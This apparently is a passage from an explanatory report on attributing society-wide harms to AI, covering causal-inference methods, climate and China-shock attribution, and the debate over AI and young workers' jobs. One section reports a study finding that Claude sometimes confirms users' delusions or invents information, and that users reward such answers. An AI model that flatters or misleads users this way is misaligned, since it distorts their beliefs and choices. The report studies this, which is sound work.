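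Suppose (the numbers are invented) that someone gives a 50% chance to the claim that recommendation engines concentrate markets, and a reliable study then finds that language models do not. If they think there is an even chance that both technologies affect markets in the same way, their confidence should fall to 25%. If they think there is only a 10% chance of this, it should fall to just 45%. (Where the technologies differ, the calculation gives language models a separate 50% chance of concentrating markets.)

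People who never say which AI they mean can change the meaning to suit their argument. A believer can count harm from chatbots as confirmation or, if chatbots do no harm, say the prediction was about surveillance. A sceptic can dismiss harm from recommendation engines because they are old technology, then cite the same engines as proof that society adapts.

### Two kinds of disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the possibility that humanity loses influence over its economy and culture as AI replaces people in them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) study individuals instead. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values.

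The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of distortion. Transcripts rarely show what a user truly values, so the ratings mainly measure the potential for disempowerment. The researchers also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as regret.

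| Distortion | A severe case | Rate of severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% of conversations |
| Value judgement | A user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | A user leaves many decisions and actions to Claude | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% of conversations |

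According to Anthropic's summary, mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". The true rates of harm are probably higher than those in the table, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. Even at the low rates, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

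The classifier came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that always returned "mild" would be within one level for every conversation that humans did not rate severe.

Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to conversations in general. This suggests a structural mechanism, since a company that trains models to please users might reward the models for misleading some users. The researchers tested this on 360 artificial prompts, using a model that scores answers during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

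Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied trends in a different sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Signs of actual disempowerment also rose that summer but fell at the end of the period. Sensitive topics took up a growing share of the sample, but the rates also rose within those topics, so the shift in topics cannot explain the whole increase.

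The increase came at about the same time as new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the researchers could not identify its cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems, or different people may have started rating conversations. Better models might also create an apparent increase by making fewer basic mistakes. If 4 of every 100 rated conversations are disempowering and 40 of the others are complaints about simple errors, fixing those errors would remove the 40 complaints and raise the rate from 4% to nearly 7%, with no more cases of disempowerment.

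This study provides little evidence about society's loss of influence, though both sides could cite it. Someone who believes in gradual disempowerment can point to the rising trend, and a sceptic can point out that severe cases occur in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But by Sharma and colleagues' definition, even a prisoner can be empowered within the limits of the situation. So can someone who has lost a job and all political influence to AI, provided that they understand what has happened and still act on their own values. A society of such people would show no disempowerment by the study's measure, even while losing control of its future. The study could also find disempowerment among millions of people who had kept their jobs and their votes, if chatbots misled them.

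The researchers do suggest a link between the two. If people who defer to AI outcompete those who work without it, important work may gradually stop reflecting human values. Testing this would require comparing both groups' success and output, which the study did not do. It also had no counterfactual, so it cannot show whether the same users would have got worse advice from friends or horoscopes.

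### Refinement or moving the goalposts?

People often have good reasons to change a definition, especially when the old one was vague. We can try to tell an honest refinement from an evasion by asking whether the author made the change before seeing the data, and whether more outcomes would refute the claim under the new definition. The table shows how these questions would apply to a prediction that AI will make markets more concentrated by 2035.

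| | More ways to fail | Fewer ways to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the data | "The top four firms' share will rise by ten points." This is a refinement. | "AI could make markets more concentrated." This is an honest retreat to a weaker claim. |
| After seeing the data | "It will rise by ten points where firms train their own models, and nowhere else." This is a new prediction. | "We meant concentration of influence, not of sales." This is moving the goalposts. |

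An author who makes a new prediction after seeing the data should admit that the old one failed and test the new one only on later data.

By this test, Shah and colleagues refined the idea of structural risk, because a claim that uses their definition is wrong if one company could have prevented the harm. Kilian's broad category makes such claims harder to refute, but it would be unfair to call this an evasion, because Kilian was not trying to save a failed prediction. The AI Act's definition is unusual because its scope can change whenever a company releases a better model, even if its wording doesn't. Forecasters who use it should therefore specify in advance which models they mean.

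Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions, so other researchers can apply the same definition to later conversations or other chatbots. However, they chose the risk factors they studied, such as users' vulnerability, partly because these had stood out in early analyses of real conversations, so the link between those factors and disempowerment needs checking on new data. Someone who predicted that society would lose influence has swapped that claim for an easier one after seeing the data if they now count the rise in distorted conversations as success. So has a sceptic who predicted that chatbots would not distort people's judgement and now says that only society-wide effects count.

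## How can a society-wide harm be attributed to AI and not to other causes?

People who agree on what counts as a harm can still disagree about what caused it. Statisticians usually approach the question through potential outcomes, the results a person, firm or country would have with and without a supposed cause. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) defines the effect of the cause as the difference between the two outcomes, the same subtraction the IPCC uses for climate change. Nobody can observe both outcomes, because a firm, for example, cannot both adopt AI and not adopt it. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

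There are two general ways around this problem. One is to assume that the thing under study would behave the same way on another occasion. For example, someone can learn what a light switch does by flicking it on and off, provided the light wasn't already flickering by itself. The other is to estimate an average effect, rather than the effect in each individual case, by comparing many units that had the cause with many that did not. Holland stresses that both depend on assumptions that usually can't be tested.

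National economies fluctuate constantly, so we can learn little about AI's effects by comparing 2026 with 2021. The world also has only one economy, so researchers cannot average out the fluctuations across several. They therefore compare parts of society, such as firms, occupations or regions, and hope that the effects they find there add up to the effect on the whole.

### How much of a risk is due to AI?

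Epidemiologists express the contribution of a cause as an attributable fraction. If P1 is the probability of a harm with AI, and P0 is its probability without AI, then:

attributable fraction = 1 − P0/P1

Suppose AI raises the chance of a banking crisis in any given year from 1% to 2%. The fraction of that risk attributable to AI is 1 − 1/2, or 50%. In a thousand such years, we should expect 20 crises, 10 more than without AI.

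The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses "probability of necessity" for the probability that an event would not have happened without a cause, given that both occurred. Tian and Pearl (2013) show in *Probabilities of Causation* that the attributable fraction is a valid measure of this probability only under two assumptions. Unless both hold, an attributable fraction of 50% does not establish that, if a crisis happens next year, there is a 50% chance that AI caused it.

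One assumption is no confounding. Suppose researchers got the 2% from countries that use a lot of AI and the 1% from countries that use little. If the heavy users also have riskier banks, and would have faced a 1.5% risk without AI, the correct fraction is 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%.

The other assumption is that AI never prevents a crisis that would otherwise have happened. This is doubtful, since banks might also use AI to spot bad loans. In the extreme case, AI prevents every crisis that would have happened without it and causes twice as many in other years. The risk still rises from 1% to 2%, but AI is responsible for every crisis that occurs. So if AI can prevent crises as well as cause them, the share of crises caused by AI is at least 50% and could be as high as 100%. Courts have often used a doubling of risk as their test of legal responsibility. Tian and Pearl's result implies that this test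 is cautious, as long as there is no confounding.

A cause can be necessary but far from sufficient. *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of someone who fires a gun in a seemingly deserted place and hits a stranger a kilometre away. The victim would have been unharmed without the shot, but nearly every shot like it would have missed. In the banking example, if we added AI to a year that had neither AI nor a crisis, the chance of a crisis would be 1 − 0.98/0.99, or about 1%. It can therefore be reasonable to blame AI for a past crisis and still expect no crisis next year.

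*What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) argues that the fraction tells us how much harm we could avoid only if we can say how someone would remove the cause while changing nothing else. Getting rid of obesity through diet would affect death rates very differently from getting rid of it through liposuction. Similarly, AI's share of job losses could be quite different depending on whether we compare today's world with one in which nobody had invented chatbots or one in which governments banned them last year. In the first, investors would have spent the money for data centres on something else, which might have created jobs. In the second, firms would be rushing to rebuild departments they had closed.

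Levine also points out that defining a cause broadly tends to inflate the fraction of cases attributed to it. If being over 15 counts as a risk factor for breast cancer, it accounts for practically all cases, but that result is not useful. Someone who counts every recommendation engine and spam filter as AI can probably attribute more harm to AI than someone who counts only language models.

### Why shares of blame need not add up to 100%

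Suppose a company cuts a job that it would have kept if borrowing had been cheaper or if AI had been unable to do the work. Expensive borrowing and AI then each account for 100% of the loss, so their shares add up to 200%.

A company might cut a job when either AI or high borrowing costs would have been reason enough. Removing only one cause would not have saved the job, so by this measure each accounts for 0% of the loss, even though the job would have survived if both had been absent.

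Real layoffs are likely to be a mixture. The table shows 100 lost jobs (the numbers are invented).

| What it took to cut the job | Jobs lost | Saved without AI | Saved with cheap loans | Saved with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and expensive loans together | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Either one | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| AI, whatever loans cost | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Expensive loans, whatever AI could do | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
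| Total | 100 | 60 | 50 | 100 |

Here AI accounts for 60% of the losses and expensive loans for 50%. Proving that loans accounted for half the losses would therefore not prove that AI accounted for at most half. Levine notes that when researchers consider causes one at a time, the fractions usually sum to more than 100%, because a heart attack attributable to high blood pressure is often attributable to high cholesterol too.

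Epidemiologists call it redundant causation when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) argues that some redundancy is always present and can make a true cause appear not to be one. *Causal models in epidemiology* explains that the usual formulas also can't account for cases that would have happened eventually but happened sooner because of the cause. If AI leads a firm to close a call centre in 2026 that it would otherwise have closed in 2029, a study of employment in 2030 will find no effect, although the staff lost three years of work.

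Structural predictions assume this kind of redundancy among companies, so each company's attributable fraction can be close to zero while AI's is large.

### What happens when the comparison group is affected too

Researchers who study AI and employment usually start from AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or change. They then compare trends in more and less exposed occupations. The standard method is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the exposed group. If employment falls by 8% among translators and rises by 2% among plumbers, the estimated effect is a fall of 10 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changes both groups equally, such as a general recession. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount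 without AI.

It also relies on AI having no effect on the comparison group. Researchers often leave this assumption unstated, and the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) uses vaccines to show how it can fail. In a small trial, vaccinating some people makes no difference to the rest. But if enough people get the vaccine to produce herd immunity, the unvaccinated stay healthy too, and a comparison of the two groups would suggest that the vaccine does almost nothing.

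Structural predictions nearly always imply these effects, called spillovers, because they describe pressures that spread from one organisation to another. Suppose there are 100 exposed jobs and 100 unexposed jobs, and both numbers would have stayed the same without AI. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| | Exposed jobs | Unexposed jobs | Difference-in-differences | Change in total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
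| Workers move | 100 → 90 | 100 → 110 | −20 | 0 |
| The harm spreads | 100 → 90 | 100 → 90 | 0 | −20 |
| Users of AI take rivals' customers | 100 → 105 | 100 → 85 | +20 | −10 |

In the first case, ten office workers lose their jobs and become carers. Office work has lost ten jobs and care work has gained ten, so the method gives a gap of 20, although total employment has not changed. In the second, the ten who lose their jobs stop eating out, so restaurants lay off ten people as well. The method shows no gap, although 20 jobs have been lost. The third case could arise in a study that compares firms. Firms that use AI grow by taking customers from those that don't, so AI seems to create jobs while total employment falls.

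*Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (Mealli and Viviens, 2025) proves that when spillovers can take any form, a difference-in-differences study gives the effect on the exposed group minus the effect on the comparison group, but not the size or direction of either effect. A prediction of mass unemployment concerns the sum of the two effects, so even a perfectly executed study of this kind measures the wrong quantity.

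Randomly choosing who gets AI would not solve the problem, because spillovers also muddle the results of randomised experiments. Michael Sobel proved this in 2006, according to *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026), which describes spillovers as one of the main unresolved challenges in evaluating policy.

Researchers can estimate a range for the job losses if they assume a limit on the spillovers. Suppose they are confident that AI changed the number of unexposed jobs by no more than five in either direction. A measured gap of −20 then means that between 15 and 25 exposed jobs disappeared, and that the total fell by between 10 and 30.

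Researchers can also compare larger units. Mealli and Viviens show that if spillovers stay within each group, the method correctly measures the total effect on the exposed group. Comparing whole cities would therefore capture the effect on restaurants that depend on office workers. But there are fewer cities than firms, and fewer countries than cities, so estimates for larger units are less precise. Some spillovers, such as a fall in world wages, would reach every country.

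### Climate scientists simulate the missing world

Climate scientists have only one planet, and the greenhouse effect acts on all of it, so they use computer models built on the physics of the atmosphere and oceans. As Hannart and colleagues explain, researchers run a model many times with the influence they are studying, such as greenhouse gas emissions, and many times without it. They count how often a particular kind of extreme weather occurs in each set of runs to estimate P1 and P0. Confounding is not a problem inside the model, because the researchers set the emissions themselves.

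Hannart and colleagues use the European heatwave of 2003 as an example, when the average summer temperature was more than 1.6°C above normal. They take such a summer to occur once in 1,250 years without human influence and once in 125 years with it. Its probability in any given year is then 0.08% without human influence and 0.8% with it, so the probability that emissions were necessary is 1 − 0.08/0.8, or 90%. The probability that they were sufficient is only about 0.7%.

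Hannart and colleagues then ask why at least one heatwave like that of 2003 occurred in 200 years of industry, instead of why it happened in 2003. If the annual risks had been constant, which they admit is unrealistic, emissions would have raised the chance of at least one from about 15% to 80%. Emissions would then have been about 80% likely to be necessary for such a heatwave and about 80% likely to be sufficient. Similarly, whether AI caused a banking crisis in 2031 is a separate question from whether it caused at least one before 2050, and the answers could differ just as much.

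The simulations have serious limits. Based on their results, the heatwave could have been anything from a once-in-350-years to a once-in-2,500-years event without human influence, and Hannart and colleagues simply picked a value in that range. The simulations take so much computing that researchers can usually do only 10 to 100 runs, far too few to count once-in-a-thousand-years events. They therefore have to assume how quickly extremes become rarer, and *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) examines how much those assumptions matter. The models also simplify the real climate. Even so, the field developed quickly. Otto recalls in *Attribution of Weather and Climate Events* (2017) that it had been only a theoretical possibility ten years earlier.

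Nobody has a comparable model of society. To simulate the world with and without AI, researchers would need equations for how managers, voters and generals respond to new incentives, and people disagree about those responses. If a modeller assumed that firms replace staff with AI whenever it is cheaper, the model would show AI destroying jobs, but that result would be no more convincing than the assumption.

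### How economists measured the China shock

Autor, Dorn and Hanson faced a problem more like that of attributing harm to AI. Between 1990 and 2007, the share of working-age Americans employed in manufacturing fell by a third, while imports from China grew more than tenfold. But automation and recessions also affected factories, and the country as a whole was only one case.

In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a local labour market. They measured each zone's exposure to Chinese imports by the industries it started with. If a zone had 5% of the country's furniture workers, they assigned it 5% of the growth in furniture imports from China. They did this for every manufacturing industry, added up the amounts and divided by the number of workers in the zone.

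A simple comparison would still have been misleading, because Americans import more when they are buying more of everything, and that spending also supports factories at home. Autor and colleagues needed to isolate import growth unrelated to American demand. They used China's exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan, to predict how much each US industry's imports would have grown because China had become a stronger competitor. These exports served as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. Using it made the estimated effect about three and a half times as large.

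Autor and colleagues found that an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people in manufacturing by about 0.6 percentage points. They also found that the zones Chinese imports later hit hardest had not been losing manufacturing jobs any faster than others between 1970 and 1990, which makes a long-running local decline a less likely explanation. But they could not rule out that new technology in all the rich countries had weakened the same industries.

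Multiplying this effect by the total growth in imports suggests that China accounts for 44% of the fall in manufacturing's share of employment. Autor and colleagues preferred a more conservative 21%, or about 1.5 million jobs. This figure counts only the import growth that came from changes on China's side, which was roughly half of the total.

Both figures also rely on the assumption that imports reduced the number of manufacturing jobs across the country and did not just move them around, as in the "workers move" row of the table above. Autor and colleagues needed this assumption to get a national total, because the comparison shows only that exposed zones lost more of these jobs than other zones did. They defended it by pointing out that the United States imported far more from China than it exported there, so exports were unlikely to replace the lost jobs.

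Later researchers found other weaknesses. The economies of two furniture-making towns tend to rise and fall together even when the towns are a thousand miles apart, so the 722 zones provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. According to *Shift-Share Designs* (2018), the usual statistical tests do not account for this, so they far too often detect effects that do not exist.

Bloom, Handley and colleagues (2024), in *The China Shock Revisited*, studied confidential census records of individual workplaces. They agree that Chinese imports greatly reduced manufacturing employment, but they find that new service jobs made up for the loss on average. About 40% of the manufacturing loss came from workplaces that stayed open and switched to activities such as research or wholesale trade, and many of their staff kept their jobs. The gains were largest in well-educated areas, while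 service jobs barely made up for the losses in much of the Midwest and South.

Bloom and colleagues trace their disagreement with Autor and colleagues to how each team measured exposure to imports: which industry codes they used, whether they divided imports by the size of the market or by the number of workers, and which year they started from. They do not think any of these choices is necessarily right or wrong. They also acknowledge that their approach cannot capture links between regions, so it does not solve the problem of spillovers.

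In 2025 the original team, Autor, Dorn and Hanson, still attributed about a quarter of the decline in manufacturing jobs to China. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025), a retrospective for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, adds that many of the places recovered but the workers did not. Most former manufacturing workers stayed where they were, and younger workers and immigrants took the new jobs in other sectors. A study of total local employment alone would have missed this.

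China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and Autor and colleagues circulated their working paper, which used data through 2007, in 2012. A credible estimate of one effect of this large, well-recorded change therefore took about 11 years. Twelve years later, economists were still arguing about whether the change had reduced total employment.

### Which of these advantages does AI research have?

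The table compares the two successful fields with two predictions about AI.

| | Extreme weather | Chinese imports | AI and jobs | AI and nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted simulation without the cause | Yes, with limits | No | No | No |
| Many cases to compare | Yes, simulated | Yes | Yes | No |
| Records from before the cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few crises |
| Direct measure of the cause | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly secret |
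| Variation unrelated to other causes | Yes, by design | Probably | Hard to find | No |
| Comparison group free of spillovers | Not needed | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |

Researchers are best placed to attribute harm to AI when they study jobs, because they can compare hundreds of occupations and have decades of employment records from before chatbots. They have more trouble measuring the cause. Customs officers recorded the value of Chinese imports, but AI exposure is usually a proxy for what researchers want to measure. A review published by Brookings, a Washington think tank, found that measures of exposure disagree with one another and with measures of actual use. For example, several kinds of clerical work rank high on exposure but low on current use.

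Confounding is a bigger difficulty. A central concern about this research, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), is that the occupations most exposed to AI also tend to be sensitive to the wider economy. The Brookings review adds that these occupations may also differ from others in pandemic over-hiring, ease of remote work and exposure to tariffs. Interest rates also rose in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and economists disagree about which of the two did more to reduce hiring.

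An instrument like the one for Chinese imports would be hard to find for AI. Researchers could try using the spread of AI in other rich countries to predict its spread in the United States. But interest rates rose in many of those countries at about the same time, so the prediction would also reflect the effects of higher rates.

Regional comparisons are also likely to be less informative for AI than they were for China. Furniture-making was concentrated in particular towns, but the Brookings review notes that office and clerical jobs are spread fairly evenly across the country, so researchers have less contrast between places. *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does compare regions, but it acknowledges that its exposure figures are predictions, not records of adoption, and that commuting, migration and supply chains between regions may bias the results.

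Choosing a comparison group is also difficult. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) compares US occupations whose exposure to AI increased by different amounts. Part of the gap it finds arises because young people's employment held up in healthcare and other in-person services, where exposure changed little. If ageing patients were creating those jobs anyway, the gap would have widened even without AI, and the study overstates the harm to exposed workers. If AI led people to take care jobs instead of office jobs, the study counts each of them twice, as a loss in office work and a gain in care work.

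Predictions about monopoly fall between the last two columns of the table. There are many industries to compare, but a few AI developers supply most of them, so an increase in those developers' power would affect every industry at once. Nuclear escalation is so rare that investigators would have to examine a single crisis for evidence of each step, such as records of whether leaders feared for their submarines.

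## What happened when economists tested the prediction about jobs?

Economists have tested labour displacement more thoroughly than any other prediction from 2019. Since August 2025 they have argued mainly about Americans in their early twenties, whose employment has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown in the others. Some economists think AI is at least partly responsible. Others blame interest rates, the pandemic, remote work or a mixture of these.

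### What an exposure score measures

Most of these studies use exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2024 article by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. As Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues explain in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), the scores start from the US Department of Labor's list of tasks for each occupation. A task gets 1 if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if this would require extra software built on a model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average across its tasks, which ranges from 0 for dishwashers to 1 for mathematicians.

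A score of 1 means that AI could speed up everything on the mathematicians' list. Employers won't necessarily want fewer mathematicians as a result, because faster work can also make each of them more valuable. The score also doesn't show whether anyone uses AI for the job. The Anthropic Economic Index comes closer to measuring actual use by counting how often people bring each kind of task to Claude. It also separates automation, where people hand a task over, from augmentation, where they work on it with the model.

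Actual use isn't always the better measure, though. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, points out in its *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) that firms may change their hiring plans before they deploy any AI. Exposure scores could pick up these early effects, while measures of actual use would miss them.

### The canaries study

The dispute centres on *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which three Stanford economists first published in August 2025 and have since revised. They use payroll records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms employing over 26 million Americans. Their main sample follows a fixed set of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sort occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and track employment since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

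By June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and risen by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (1 − 0.89/1.10). Experienced workers had no comparable gap, which is useful evidence because much of what is unusual about exposed occupations should affect their older workers too.

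The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Departures, which include resignations and dismissals, fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay hardly responded. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks, but showed no such pattern where people mostly use it to assist with them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried five other exposure measures. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 10% to 13% on every measure, so the result does not depend on which one is used.

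The number of missing jobs is small compared with the whole workforce. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the findings monthly, workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in its sample in November 2022. About 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths. If that group had grown by 10% instead of shrinking by 11%, the firms would have had roughly 0.9% more jobs (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21). That difference would have mattered a great deal to people leaving university, but it is easy to miss in national totals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no evidence of job losses across the whole economy.

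### Why 13%, 16% and 19% are not a trend

The headline figure for the effect rose from 13% to 16% to 19%, but the last figure is based on a different measure, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

| Version of the paper | Data up to | Measure | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | Adjusted for shocks to each firm | 13% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | Adjusted for shocks to each firm | 16% |
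| August 2026 | July 2025 | Simple comparison | 15% |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | Simple comparison | 19% |

In the November version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) compared young workers who were more and less exposed to AI within the same firm in the same month. If a firm lost its cheap credit and cut all hiring equally, both groups would be affected and the comparison would not change. The newer measure only compares the growth of the two most exposed fifths with that of the other three, and this gap widened from 15% to 19% in 11 months.

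The simpler measure is easier to understand, but it doesn't adjust for shocks to particular firms. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the latest revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) admit that the adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to technical choices. This happened after they improved how they link ADP's occupation codes to outside data, such as the exposure scores, and filled in some missing occupation codes. The adjusted estimates still point to a decline among the young, but their precision depends on which firms are in the sample. The 19% figure therefore can't show whether the adjusted gap has grown since late 2025.

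### Could a hiring freeze explain it?

In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet offer the best-known rival explanation. They argue that the decline started too early for AI to be the main cause. Almost half of the fall among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, when ChatGPT was about seven months old. OpenAI did not sell a version with security assurances for companies until that August. Even at the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large firms planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

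Iscenko and Curto Millet also analysed more than 238 million online job adverts. Vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out, and then fell sharply. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising interest rates in March 2022. Google has an interest in the answer, but Frank and colleagues report that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, using a different exposure measure, also found that adverts for exposed jobs began their relative decline before ChatGPT.

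Iscenko and Curto Millet use a simple example to explain why a general fall in hiring would hurt only the young. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and firms hire and dismiss nobody for a year. The youngest group, aged 22 to 25, shrinks by 25% because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds join. The older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues move up into them.

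A total freeze is an extreme case, so suppose instead that employers cut their hiring of 22-year-olds by 20% in November 2022 and kept it at that level. The youngest group would shrink by 5 percentage points a year for four years, until the cut had reached every age in it, and then stop shrinking. In this simplified model the shortfall would be about 13% by July 2025 and 18% by June 2026, close to the 15% and 19% that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured.

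A widening gap is therefore poor evidence that AI's effect is getting stronger, since one lasting fall in hiring would produce the same pattern. The model also implies the gap should level off around the end of 2026. If it keeps widening well into 2027, something must have reduced hiring again.

However, this arithmetic is the same whatever caused the fall in hiring. It explains why the damage appears among people in their early twenties, but not why firms cut hiring more in exposed occupations or why hiring stayed low for so long. AI could explain both. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21. This is some evidence against the ageing explanation, because in those groups exposed and unexposed jobs differ less in how much they depend on new entrants.

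The job adverts create a different problem for the AI explanation. If AI mainly replaces beginners, adverts for junior roles should have fallen further than adverts for senior ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that the two fell roughly in parallel, and so did the New York Fed's economists. But an advert only shows that a firm may hire someone, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI can itself lead employers to post more jobs that they are less serious about filling.

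### Were interest rates to blame?

Iscenko and Curto Millet think exposed occupations suffered because they are sensitive to interest rates. They describe information, finance, and professional and technical services as the sectors most sensitive to the cost of capital. These sectors employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. They also cite a 2020 study by Gregor Zens, Maximilian Böck and Thomas Zörner, which found that changes in interest rates hit workers with easily automated tasks especially hard.

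In February 2026 the Stanford economists replied with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). Using data from the same study by Zens and his co-authors, they showed that occupations with more AI exposure tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but hardly at all on language models. Both sides can cite the study because the tasks that were easy to automate before 2020 are not necessarily the ones that language models do well.

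The latest version of the canaries paper also controls for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. The table shows the gap in employment growth, in percentage points, between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25.

| Controls | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Interest-rate sensitivity | −17.8 | −17.4 |
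| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Controlling for interest rates barely changes the result, but this may be because the control is poor. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that it is based on the effects of rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that make goods. It may not capture what happened to software firms and consultancies in 2022. It also treats workers of all ages alike, although higher rates may hurt young people more.

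Frank and colleagues used different data, monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. People in exposed occupations usually have a 20% to 80% lower risk of unemployment than others, but this advantage began to shrink early in 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. In a statistical model that left out interest rates, the estimated effect of exposure after ChatGPT's release was large. The effect was no longer significant when they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates.

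Their test has its own weakness, which is that rates were high for most of the time that people had been using ChatGPT, so a model can easily attribute the effects of one to the other. The most informative periods are the months before ChatGPT's release and the time after rates began to fall, but the claims data include only about a year of the second period.

The two studies also measure different things. Workers usually have to lose a job before they can claim unemployment insurance. If AI mainly stops firms from hiring new graduates, as the payroll data suggest, those graduates would rarely appear in the claims data. So Frank and colleagues have good evidence against the idea that ChatGPT caused a wave of layoffs, but much weaker evidence against the canaries result.

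Frank and colleagues partly fill this gap with the LinkedIn profiles of 10.6 million people. The classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of highly exposed jobs than earlier classes had at the same stage, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT came out. But these graduates also took a smaller share of well-paid jobs. The researchers therefore suspect that the market for graduates weakened in general, for reasons that had little to do with language models.

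Besides interest rates, a tax change and pandemic hiring could explain a slump in programming jobs. From 2022, US tax law made firms spread the deduction for research costs, including software developers' pay, over five years instead of taking it at once. Technology companies had also hired unusually large numbers of people during the pandemic. But excluding computer occupations barely changes the canaries result, and excluding technology firms shrinks it only slightly.

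### When did the decline start?

In their February 2026 reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that when they controlled for shocks to each firm, the decline among exposed young workers became significant only in 2024. They conceded that the earlier declines were probably due, at least in part, to factors other than AI.

A decline that starts in 2024 weakens the original claim that employment began to fall soon after ChatGPT's release. But it also addresses part of the Google economists' objection. Firms had far more time to adopt AI by 2024 than by June 2023, so the later decline is easier to attribute to AI.

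The payroll data raise a similar question over a longer period, because part of the decline only reversed a pandemic boom. Many staff in the most exposed occupations could work from home early in the pandemic, and young workers' employment in these occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the first 13 points of the fall were over by November 2022, and that the remaining 17 took relative employment well below its pre-pandemic level.

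If the decline were only a pandemic boom fading, it would have stopped at the pre-pandemic level. The pandemic may still have done lasting damage in some other way, for instance by disrupting the education of people now looking for their first job.

### The problem of education

As the table above shows, the gap roughly halves when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of graduates in each occupation. This result has two quite different interpretations.

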